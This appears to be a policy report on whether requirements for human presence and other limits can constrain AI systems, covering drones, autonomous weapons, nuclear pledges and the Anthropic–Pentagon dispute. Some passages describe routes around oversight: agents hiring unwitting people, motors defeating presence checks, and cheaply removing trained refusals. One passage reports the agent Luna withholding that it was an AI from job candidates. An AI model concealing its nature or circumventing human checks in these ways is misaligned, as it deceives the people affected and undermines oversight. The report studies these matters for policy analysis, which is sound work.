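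Train cabs have a longer history of such checks. A dead man's pedal applies the brakes if the driver's foot comes off it. By checking that the driver was present, the device made it easier for railways to run trains without a second person in the cab. On 31 January 2003, a driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack at the controls, and his weight held the pedal down. The train took a bend at almost twice the speed limit and overturned, killing him and six passengers. A guard at the back could have applied the emergency brake but did not.

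A vigilance device is harder to satisfy by accident. If the driver hasn't moved a control for a while, it flashes or buzzes, and the train brakes unless the driver responds within seconds. A response proves that somebody is alive and awake enough to react, but it is weaker evidence of attention, because drivers can learn to press the button without thinking, much as users of coding agents learn to click "approve". The device protects the driver's job only while the train needs a driver. Line 1 of the Paris Metro went fully driverless in 2012, and its trains have no cab.

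### Keeping a drone in sight

The American rules for small commercial drones, in force since 2016, require the pilot to be able to see the drone with the naked eye throughout the flight. Seeing the drone lets the pilot keep it away from other aircraft. The rules also forbid one person from flying two drones at once. The sight requirement ensures that someone nearby can see the drone, but not that the person is watching closely or even steering, since many drones can follow a route by themselves.

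A small drone becomes hard to see beyond about 500 metres, so a pilot standing still can cover less than one square kilometre. A drone that could fly out 10 kilometres and return would cover 400 times that area. So companies that wanted to deliver parcels or inspect power lines pressed for a change. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began by granting exceptions. In 2024 it allowed two delivery companies to fly near Dallas without anyone watching the drones from the ground.

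That year Congress ordered the FAA to write a general rule for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency published its proposal in August 2025, 11 months late, and has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version. As of 3 December, the rule had been under federal review since July. Operators without an exception must still keep their drones in sight.

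The proposal would also replace the pilot with a supervisor and flight coordinators, who oversee highly automated aircraft but don't steer them by hand. People outside the company would take on part of the work of preventing collisions. Ryan reports that crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would sometimes have to give way to drones, although not near airports or over the most crowded areas. The FAA reopened public comments on this in January, and a congressional watchdog later found gaps in the agency's planning for avoiding collisions.

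Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, expects the rule change to help emergency services, inspectors and delivery firms, so requiring pilots to keep their drones in sight holds back useful work. Pressure for further changes will continue, as industry officials quoted in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* see this rule as a starting point.

Under European Union rules that have applied since the end of 2020, low-risk drone flights need no permission, but the pilot must keep the drone in view. Other flights can go beyond the pilot's sight if a national authority accepts the operator's risk assessment. A standard scenario for sparsely populated areas also allows flights up to one kilometre from the pilot, or two kilometres with observers along the way. European law sets no date for ending the sight requirement, but it allows other methods to replace the pilot's sight, one operator at a time.

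Both systems required human eyesight for a job that sensors have gradually become able to do. The two-person rule has lasted since the early Cold War, probably because it guards against a disloyal or unstable individual, a risk that better machines don't remove. If the same holds for AI, a rule requiring a person to be present will last longer if it exists so that somebody can refuse than if it exists to catch a machine's errors, though only a few cases support this inference.

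### People hired by agents

When an action requires a person to be physically present, that person could be someone an AI system hires. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent that can hire people gains all their physical abilities, including driving, moving objects and meeting others in person. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents hire people. Its front page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles of people for hire.

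Most of the site's customers so far appear to be human. In February, *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found that 99 of 303 listings had come through channels meant for software. In May, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found that only 72 of 779 listings had a label naming an agent or bot as the employer. Neither figure shows how often an agent decided by itself to hire someone, because a person can post through a software channel and the labels depend on what users or the platform enter. In February, almost every listing was labeled "human", including all 99 from the software channels. The site's founder told Pérez Colomé (*Hire a human*, 2026) that most listings come from people who run or use agents.

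There is also much less work than the number of profiles suggests. Requesters had marked 37 of the 303 February listings as completed, but 35 of those showed no worker hired. The reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. Just under half of the May listings involved physical action, and requesters had cancelled more than half of them. YeckehZaare found only one listing in total on two rival sites.

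Even this small market shows why a hired person may be a weak safeguard. Pérez Colomé describes a job in Porto that paid €9 to walk slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and record a video. The listing gave no reason, and somebody did it. The task was probably harmless, but the worker had no way to know. Nor was the worker indispensable, because half of the February listings had at least 29 applications. A substitute was available almost at once, so refusing would have achieved little.

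The danger of people unknowingly carrying out an attack is older than AI. In 2017 two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died. Both said they thought they were taking part in a prank for a video. The attack required them to be there, but by their account they had no chance to refuse because they didn't know it was an attack.

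Andon Labs, a safety start-up, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop in San Francisco and make a profit. Luna found painters and a contractor, then hired two full-time employees. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, it did not tell candidates that it was an AI unless they pressed it. At a café run by other Andon agents, the lead agent advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers, all without help, according to Fortune (2026).

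Luna still depends on people in ways that hiring can't fix. Andon Labs signed the lease and legally employs the staff. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after the company had told it to look up its own attendance policy. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The company expects the protection of human review to be temporary, predicting in a statement quoted by blooloop that people "will not be able to stay in the loop" as this work continues.

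An AI agent can hire people to be present on its behalf, but they can go only where strangers are allowed. It can pay someone to hold a sign in a public square, but not to walk into a missile launch centre. Hiring also costs money, takes time, and creates a witness who may call the police. A presence requirement is therefore much stronger if only named people may enter and someone guards the door.

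### Robots as substitutes

General-purpose robots are not yet good substitutes for people, which Andon Labs cited as its reason for having Luna hire humans. In August a woman in San Francisco tried a humanoid housekeeper from Tau Robotics that costs $30 an hour, and thought it did a solid job. But a person was controlling it remotely (De La Cruz, 2026, *Present-Day Developments*). A robot like this still needs a human operator, but not one who is physically present. The operator could be in another country, and the company could replace one who refused.

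Skill seems to be a bigger obstacle for robots than price. In 2025 the Chinese company Unitree announced a humanoid for $5,900, and 1X began taking orders for a household robot at $20,000, or $499 a month, which is less than Tau's charge for 17 hours. Robots can't learn hand movements from internet text, so their makers buy film of people doing chores (Komando (2026), *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores*). RentAHuman lists recording household chores among the jobs it has handled, so some of its workers are helping to train robots that could replace them.

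A cheap motor can defeat most of the presence requirements described above, though, without a humanoid robot. Touching a key, holding down a pedal and turning a valve are each a single movement. Two motors could turn both launch keys if guards, inspections and strict control over what enters the room didn't prevent it. An ordinary office has no comparable safeguards, so the owner of a server room who gets tired of walking to it can fit a motor in an afternoon.

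Changing large numbers of installations takes longer. If it takes two hours to put a motor on a gas valve, 100 fitters would need 125 working days, or about six months, to convert 50,000 valves. They would be working in people's cellars, so residents would probably notice.

### Who could refuse, and what they would know

| Who must be present | Would one person's refusal stop the task? | Would that person know what is at stake? |
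|---|---|---|
| Two-person team maintaining a nuclear weapon | Yes, until a qualified replacement arrives | Yes, the rule requires knowledge of the task |
| Missile launch crew | No, other crews can launch | They know the effects, but not whether the order is justified |
| Holder of a security key | Only if nobody else has a valid key | Only if a trustworthy screen explains the request |
| Train driver | Yes, until another driver arrives | Mostly, since the driver can see the track and signals |
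| Drone pilot within sight | Yes, until another pilot arrives | They can see the flight, but may not know its purpose |
| Person hired through a website | Rarely, because others have applied | Often not |

The maintenance team comes closest to being really able to refuse. Its members are hard to replace quickly, they understand the work, and the rules require them to stop a wrong act. An AI company could copy this for a few tasks, such as connecting a new model to a power grid, by requiring two named engineers from different organisations. The comparison might fail because the Air Force can punish a breach and pays for guards, while a company may do neither.

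The person's location also matters because it affects what they can check for themselves. An engineer who goes down to the cellar to close a gas valve can smell whether there is a leak, and can refuse to close the valve if there isn't one. Missile launch officers underground have only the order to go on.

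## Limits on autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

A drone pilot can attack a tank from ten kilometres away and see what the drone is about to hit, as long as the radio link works. The pilot can therefore refuse on better grounds than a missile launch officer, who sees only an order. An autonomous weapon needs no pilot when it attacks. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 defines it as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The weapon counts as supervised if an operator watches and can halt the attack, and as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

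Some autonomous weapons are old, such as the sea mine, which a ship can set off with nobody watching. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has used since about 1980, can fire at incoming missiles by itself, because a supersonic missile first detected 25 kilometres away arrives in about half a minute. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people still can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

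### Ways to limit a weapon's reach

A designer can limit what a weapon attacks, where, for how long and how many times, and can require it to have an operator. The designer can build each limit into the hardware or leave it to software and orders.

| Limit | Built into the weapon | Left to software or orders |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | A missile that can home only on radar signals | An image-recognition program set to ignore people |
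| Area | Enough battery for ten kilometres | A boundary on a digital map |
| Duration | A fuze that stops working when its battery runs down | A timer that a technician can reset |
| Number of attacks | A single warhead | An instruction to stop after three |
| Required operator | A fuze that needs a signal from the operator for each attack | A rule that somebody must be watching |

Governments have already agreed to a strict limit on how long some weapons can stay active. Under a 1996 protocol on mines, at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. A battery that runs down is an accepted way to meet the second requirement. This limit is structural because the mine stops working regardless of what its owner wants.

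Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has recommended banning some autonomous weapons and limiting the rest. It wants to ban those that attack people and those whose effects users can't adequately predict. It would restrict the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, limit the duration, area and scale of their use, and keep them away from civilians. People would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off in time. The limits on duration and area are the easiest to make structural. Keeping the weapons away from civilians depends on whoever chooses where to launch them.

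The American standard is looser. Directive 3000.09 requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this doesn't require manual control or human approval of each attack. A commander can study an area, decide that the weapon suits it, and let the weapon choose its targets there. The 2023 version also requires a weapon to finish within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. The time and area limit could be structural if engineers built it into the fuze, but "appropriate judgment" is a behavioural restraint on the people who use the weapon.

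### When jamming cuts the pilot's link

Pilots steer most of the small attack drones in Ukraine by radio, using video from an onboard camera. The enemy can jam the link by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. The link is usually weakest just before impact, when the drone is close to the target's jammer and low enough for trees or hills to block the signal. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian drones of this kind failed to reach their targets, for reasons including jamming and pilot error.

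A required link has other drawbacks for an army. The pilot's transmitter can give away their position, and each drone needs its own pilot. So both sides have fitted some drones with a small computer that takes over at the end:

1. The pilot finds a tank and marks it on the screen.
2. The computer follows the marked shape from one video frame to the next.
3. The drone steers towards the shape, even if the link fails.

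At 25 metres a second, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds. Automating that stretch seems to make attacks much more likely to succeed. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington reported in March 2025 that such guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. If a drone costs $500 and the extra computer $100, the cost per hit falls from about $3,300 without the computer, at 15 per cent success, to $800 with it, at 75 per cent. Those success rates come from wartime accounts, and nobody has run a controlled trial. The best crews may have received the new equipment first.

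The evidence on use is patchier. In July 2025 the company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year, under an American contract. That would equip fewer than one in fifty of the roughly two million drones Ukraine was already making each year. Russia's Lancet drone can also follow a marked target. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that a newer Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and choose targets by itself. This claim comes from Russia's enemy, and it doesn't show how often the V2U attacks targets that no pilot chose.

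Whether a person or the weapon picks the target matters for any limit. A drone that follows the tank its pilot marked is semi-autonomous under the American definition, while the V2U, if it works as described, is autonomous. The directive's original 2012 version required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft not pick new targets after losing contact, which jamming can cause.

A time limit would preserve much of this distinction with little loss of military usefulness. Suppose the fuze goes dead 30 seconds after the link fails. The drone can still complete its 20-second run at the tank. If its software also lets it look for other targets, it can fly only 750 metres and, with a camera that covers a strip 200 metres wide, search 0.15 square kilometres. With ten minutes of battery and no time limit, it could search 3 square kilometres, 20 times as much. (The speeds and distances are plausible,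 but the example is invented.) A time limit also suits a jammed drone better than a boundary on a map, because jammers block satellite navigation too, while a clock needs no outside signal.

Even so, the pilot can't call off the attack in those 20 seconds if the tank's crew surrender or an ambulance pulls up beside them. The computer might also lose the tank and follow the ambulance. And soldiers often modify cheap drones in workshops near the front, where someone could lengthen the 30 seconds to ten minutes and no one abroad could check.

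For at least some attacks, an army can overcome jamming by controlling drones through a cable instead of making them more autonomous. In 2024 Russia began using many drones that trail a hair-thin optical fibre, and Ukraine followed. The fibre carries the pilot's commands and the drone's video, and radio jamming can't disrupt it. The spool adds weight, the fibre can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range, but the pilot stays in control until impact.

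### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which includes the protocol on mines. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

The discussions were supposed to lead to a decision at the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Most of the states there wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). At the midpoint, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to finish within a year, according to Guardian coverage cited in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

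Russia had blocked the agenda on the first day, and on the last night its delegation reportedly lacked instructions to accept any negotiations. The majority kept making concessions, and by two in the morning the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer promised a treaty. Løvold writes that Russia still objected, and that by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. The conference adopted that version shortly before five. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

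Løvold, who favours a treaty, also blames the United States for helping Russia weaken the text over several months. The United States has long preferred voluntary rules, and in 2023 it launched a non-binding political declaration on the military use of AI. China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. But in a 2022 paper it defined unacceptable autonomous weapons so narrowly that the term covers only weapons that nobody can stop once they have started and that can learn to exceed human expectations. Few generals would want such a weapon, so China would give up very little under the ban.

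In Geneva in 1932, governments could not agree on which weapons were aggressive, and they now disagree there on which are autonomous. A treaty could partly avoid this dispute by setting measurable limits, as the mines protocol did with its 30-day and 120-day deadlines. For example, a rule that every drone must shut down within 30 seconds of losing contact with its pilot would apply whether or not the drone was classed as autonomous. This inference from mines may be too hopeful, because an inspector can test a sample of mines far more easily than software that changes every few weeks.

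The treaty's supporters could also negotiate outside the CCW. Opponents of anti-personnel mines did so in the 1990s and had a ban within about a year, and in December 2024 the UN General Assembly backed further talks on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3. But Russia, China and the United States never joined the mine ban, and members on NATO's eastern border have recently left it, which shows that states may abandon such treaties when they feel threatened. A ban on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would mostly bind states that have few of them.

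### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to set limits. Anthropic's contracts with the Defense Department prohibited using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

The company refused a day early. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), conceded that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. But he wrote that today's leading models were "simply not reliable enough" and offered to help improve them. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and could choose another supplier.

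The Pentagon objected to a company having a say over lawful operations. Its spokesman had said that it did not want AI weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, and in April the Congressional Research Service noted that no leading AI model was publicly known to be in such a weapon. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael was concerned that the software might stop working, citing Anthropic's ability to change the model and an executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from a think tank close to the administration, also argues that a vendor who reserves such control creates "operational uncertainty".

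On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then formally labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results under different laws.

In August a district judge in California found the government's actions illegal. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls them retaliation for criticism. It describes the disputed limit as "purely contractual", because Anthropic can't enforce it technically or see directly how the department uses Claude. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports the majority's reasoning that Anthropic had no "kill switch", but it shapes Claude's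 behaviour when it trains each new version, and the department can't use a model "trapped in amber" for ever. The dissenting judge thought the law was aimed at sabotage and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

The courts were partly describing different things, since Anthropic had no control over a model it had already delivered but considerable influence over the next one. Neither the contract nor Anthropic's training of Claude would be a structural limit on a weapon, because the contract bound the department only while it chose to comply, and any reluctance trained into Claude would be a behavioural restraint.

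Anthropic was also replaceable. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors, and Amodei promised to keep the models available during a handover, so the refusal never interrupted any work. The department ordered the products removed within 180 days, by 2 September. On 11 September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the classified work would be off Anthropic's models by October. Replacing the company would therefore take about seven months, which is slow for software but much too fast to give the supplier a veto.

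Both rulings stand for now. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. On 20 November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

### Whether AI makes human judgement matter more

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that AI makes people more important in war. By their account, AI makes prediction easier, where prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a blurred vehicle is a tank. A decision also needs data and judgement, and judgement includes deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. As prediction becomes easier, data and judgement become more valuable, just as cheaper printers increase the demand for paper.

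To see what prediction leaves out, suppose a commander values destroying an enemy tank at *V* and counts hitting a civilian lorry by mistake as a loss of *H*. If the software puts the probability of a tank at *p*, the commander should attack only if

*p* × *V* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

If hitting a lorry full of civilians would do nine times as much harm as destroying a tank would do good, the software should fire only when the probability that its target is a tank exceeds 90 per cent. If the harm and the good are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. Better software can estimate the probability more accurately, but it can't determine how the commander should weigh the civilians' lives against the tank.

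Goldfarb and Lindsay expected automation to work where data are good and the judgement is clear, and to fail otherwise. They also expected enemies to attack the data, armies to become more complicated organisations, and controversy to persist.

Much of this has held up. A drone's last 500 metres are the sort of task they thought machines could take over, because the pilot has already made the judgement and the camera supplies the data. Jamming and decoys are attacks on data. The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be its 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). An internal memo has since set deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic was over whose judgement should count.

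Their account of AI has held up less well. Treating AI as a prediction machine was reasonable in 2022, but AI agents now plan and carry out long tasks. They can propose values for *V* and *H* as readily as for *p*, and a commander short of time may accept all three.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, from interviews with intelligence officers, that the army had used a system called Lavender to list suspected militants in Gaza, and that an officer might spend 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The army denied that the system picked targets and said analysts checked each target independently. If the officers' account is right, people exercised very little judgement over decisions where it mattered enormously.

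A few people can also make a judgement once and have software apply it ten thousand times. Once someone has chosen the 90 per cent threshold, the software can apply it to every vehicle. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore give a good reason to want people in military decisions, but they don't show that an army would have to stop if those people refused.

### Why nuclear pledges come more easily

Governments that can't agree on drones have found it easier to agree on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had made similar promises in 2022. A month after Lima, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring deliberate human action to launch nuclear weapons.

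Countries give up little by making these promises because a faster decision would gain them little. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and an American president might have ten minutes of that to decide. A computer could save most of those ten minutes, but a submarine hidden at sea can retaliate hours or days later, so a country that has one loses very little by waiting. A mistaken launch could kill millions of people. For the drone with a jammed link, 20 seconds without a pilot may determine whether the attack succeeds, and a mistake, however terrible for the people it hits, would do much less harm.

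Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could respond, so in the 1980s they built a retaliation system called Perimeter. Once switched on in a crisis, it would check for nuclear explosions and for lost contact with the leadership. They considered making it fully automatic, but left the last step to a few officers in a deep bunker. Perimeter was partly meant to prevent a hasty launch, because leaders who were sure of retaliation had less reason to act on an uncertain warning.

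Speed matters more to a country whose forces or leaders might not survive a first strike. In 2022 North Korea passed a law requiring a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. That may mean officers would carry out orders prepared in advance, but the wording would also allow a machine to launch the strike. The Pentagon has reported that China is moving towards launching on warning, before enemy missiles land. If so, speed will matter more to Beijing than it used to, and its pledge will become harder to keep.

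The pledge is also only a behavioural restraint. It came without definitions, inspections or penalties, and either government could break it in secret. The United States backs its promise with some structural limits, since its coded locks and two-person crews mean a launch physically needs people. It has been less willing to accept a wider commitment, and in late 2025 both it and Russia voted against a resolution the UN General Assembly passed on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems.

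The Lima statement's wording also leaves a large gap, because it covered only the decision itself, while the American promise of 2022 covered every action critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Software that filtered the warnings could keep such doubts from reaching anyone, and if a president then ordered a launch, it would still count as a human decision under the Lima statement.

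## Whether the limits would survive competition

Governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear launches partly because a faster launch would gain them little. Most limits on AI systems add wages and delays every day, and an owner who keeps a limit may lose business to a rival without it. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They were writing about the pace of AI research, but limits on what a finished system may do face the same pressure.

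### When two rivals would both keep a limit

Suppose two companies use AI agents to run power stations on the same grid. At both companies, an agent can't start or stop a station until an engineer turns a key. Either company could remove this limit by replacing the key with a switch the agent controls.

Each company would earn $20 million a month if the limit were free and nothing went wrong. Keeping the limit costs *c* a month in wages and missed sales. A company that drops the limit while its rival keeps it takes business worth *s* a month from the rival. But an agent acting alone may black out the grid, at an expected cost to each company of $12 million a month if one company drops the limit and $16 million if both do. The second agent adds only $4 million because some of its blackouts would hit a grid that was already down.

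The table shows one company's monthly profit in millions of dollars. All the figures are invented.

| Limit | Both keep it | Only this company drops it | Only the rival drops it | Both drop it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive (*c* = 6, *s* = 8) | 14 | 16 | −6 | 4 | Both drop it |
| Moderate (*c* = 2, *s* = 4) | 18 | 12 | 2 | 4 | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| Cheap (*c* = 1, *s* = 2) | 19 | 10 | 5 | 4 | Both keep it |

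If the limit is expensive, each company earns more by dropping it, whatever the other does. Both therefore drop it and earn 4, although each would have earned 14 if both had kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the limit is cheap, each company earns more by keeping it, even when its rival doesn't.

With a moderate limit, the outcome depends on trust. If a company thinks its rival will keep the limit with probability *q*, it should keep its own when

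12*q* + 4(1 − *q*) > *c* + *s*

For the moderate limit in the table, *c* + *s* is 6, so a company needs to be only 25 per cent sure that its rival will keep the limit. If *c* + *s* were 10, it would need to be 75 per cent sure. A cheaper limit therefore also requires less trust.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) is a trust dilemma, like the moderate case. A race could provoke a war, produce a system that nobody controls, or give whoever controls it enough power to end democracy at home. States that understood these dangers would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. The argument is good if leaders see the dangers and care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman assume this because advocates of racing do too.

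This argument applies much less well to everyday limits. If an insurer's agent wrongly rejects a claim, the customer bears most of the cost, so the insurer has less reason to keep a person involved. Liability can shift some of that cost back to the insurer. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei arguing that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz and Amodei both think liability isn't enough by itself. A law that made every competitor keep the limit would do more, because no company could then win customers by dropping it.

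Companies also compete for longer than a month. With the expensive limit, a company that drops it earns an extra $2 million a month until its rival follows, and then $10 million a month less than when both kept the limit. Over a year, dropping the limit pays only if the rival takes more than ten months to follow. Even an expensive limit can therefore last if rivals notice quickly and the early advantage isn't decisive.

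### How quickly an owner can remove a limit

The reply that Science for Peace gave Flanagan also applies to limits on AI. They reassure others only if the reversal time exceeds the time others need to notice the change plus the time they need to respond, or

*R* > *N* + *A*

Applying this condition to AI is an inference. It may fail if an owner can prepare in secret and then remove many limits at once, because others would not get the early warning that a tank factory might give them.

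The time needed to reverse training is the hardest figure to estimate. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals about AI, Patell and Guest (2026) point out that anyone with a model's weights (its parameters) can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. O'Brien and colleagues found that missing knowledge takes longer to restore, although their models were small.

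If an inspector visits every 90 days and a rival needs another 60 to respond, the limit has to take more than 150 days to remove.

| Limit | Time to remove it | Basis for the figure | More than 150 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission setting | Ten minutes | Illustrative | No |
| Trained refusal | A few days | Illustrative, though Patell and Guest report that the work is cheap | No |
| Knowledge left out of a leading model | One to four months | Illustrative | No |
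| 50,000 gas valves without motors | About six months with 100 fitters | Calculated from illustrative figures | Yes, by a few weeks |
| A data centre that nobody has built | Two years | Illustrative | Yes |

Japan needed a little over three years to acquire longer-range missiles, which gives a real example of how long it can take to add missing hardware. All these times apply only if the owner has no quicker route. A company that keeps an unfiltered version of its model can switch to it in minutes, and one that already has the motors in a warehouse has done part of the work.

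A rival may also be able to respond within minutes by lifting its own limit. How much safety this provides depends on how much advantage a short lead gives. An hour's head start would let an electricity company sell only a little more power, but it might let a state launching a cyberattack disable its rival's networks before anyone there could respond. Both states would then have a reason to strike first in a crisis, as Egypt and Israel did when their bombers sat on open airfields.

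### How a powerful state could reassure its rivals

Patell and Guest study a very hard version of this problem. In their scenario, the United States seems about to build AI that would give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could get its way over any other country and keep doing so. A rival that fears for its survival may attack before the AI is ready. The United States might want to promise not to use the advantage against the rival, but the rival has two reasons to doubt the promise.

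American power may change. A penalty that would deter the United States today, such as lost trade or a damaged reputation, might hardly matter if AI had made the country far richer and stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. American intentions may also change, because a new president takes office or the same president finds domination more tempting once it is possible. This is the type shift problem, and it is close to Flanagan's worry about Gorbachev's successors.

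States often make their intentions believable through costly signals. Mobilising troops, for example, shows that a government is serious because a bluffer would rather not pay for it. Such signals don't work for reassurance here, because a government that planned to dominate its rivals would gladly make sacrifices to look peaceful. It has even more to gain than a peaceful government from avoiding an early war. Only a loss that depends on what the government does later can change its behaviour.

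In their simplest model, an aggressive government keeps its promise only if it would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination. With invented numbers, a government that would lose 120 by breaking its promise would keep it if domination were worth 100, but not if AI raised that value to 300. One proposal for making the loss large enough is to put many American AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control. Americans could use the chips remotely as long as the United States kept its promise, and the host could seize or destroy them if it didn't. This requires that the United States be unable to take the chips back by force, which is a strong assumption about a country with a decisive advantage.

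The alternative is what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, an action taken now that makes domination very difficult or impossible later. They suggest two ways to limit AI systems for this purpose. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model's specification, the document that describes how it should behave. Patell and Guest concede that Americans might easily get round this, so it would mostly be a signal. In this report's terms, it is a behavioural restraint. Alternatively, special hardware could prevent AI systems from having certain dangerous abilities, but it may take several years to develop. Even then, a system that couldn't design weapons might do general research that led to them, or help build a successor without the limit.

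Their closest counterpart to non-offensive defence is the "active shield", an idea that Eric Drexler put forward in 1987. This is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. It would reassure a rival only if

- the rival could confirm that the weapon really had this limit and that nobody was building replacements without it;
- such weapons made up a large part of the arsenal;
- neither side could fool the weapon about whether an attack had happened.

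A limit based on location is easier to build than one that depends on determining who attacked first. Patell and Guest give the example of a Minuteman missile that disables itself on entering an adversary's airspace. But that missile couldn't be used to retaliate either, so the limit seems better suited to interceptors, which operate over their own country's territory.

They also consider automatic degradation, in which a first strike by the United States would trigger damage to its own assets. For instance, a switch might cut the power to important military data centres. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent, since a complaint could bring back UN sanctions automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. But an enemy could shut the data centres down by faking evidence of an American strike. An override would protect against that, but would also let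 the United States escape the penalty. The United States could also escape it, more slowly, by building new systems without the switch.

Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such mechanisms today. Their case for milder measures is stronger. If a rival doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, or that the United States would abuse it, a little reassurance might be enough to prevent an attack. The reassurance would also need to last only until the rival caught up or the situation otherwise changed. Limits on armies have sometimes provided this kind of temporary reassurance, although inspections under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe ended while the danger remained.

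### What one company's restraint achieved

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic was slowing down in several ways. It had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he said that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

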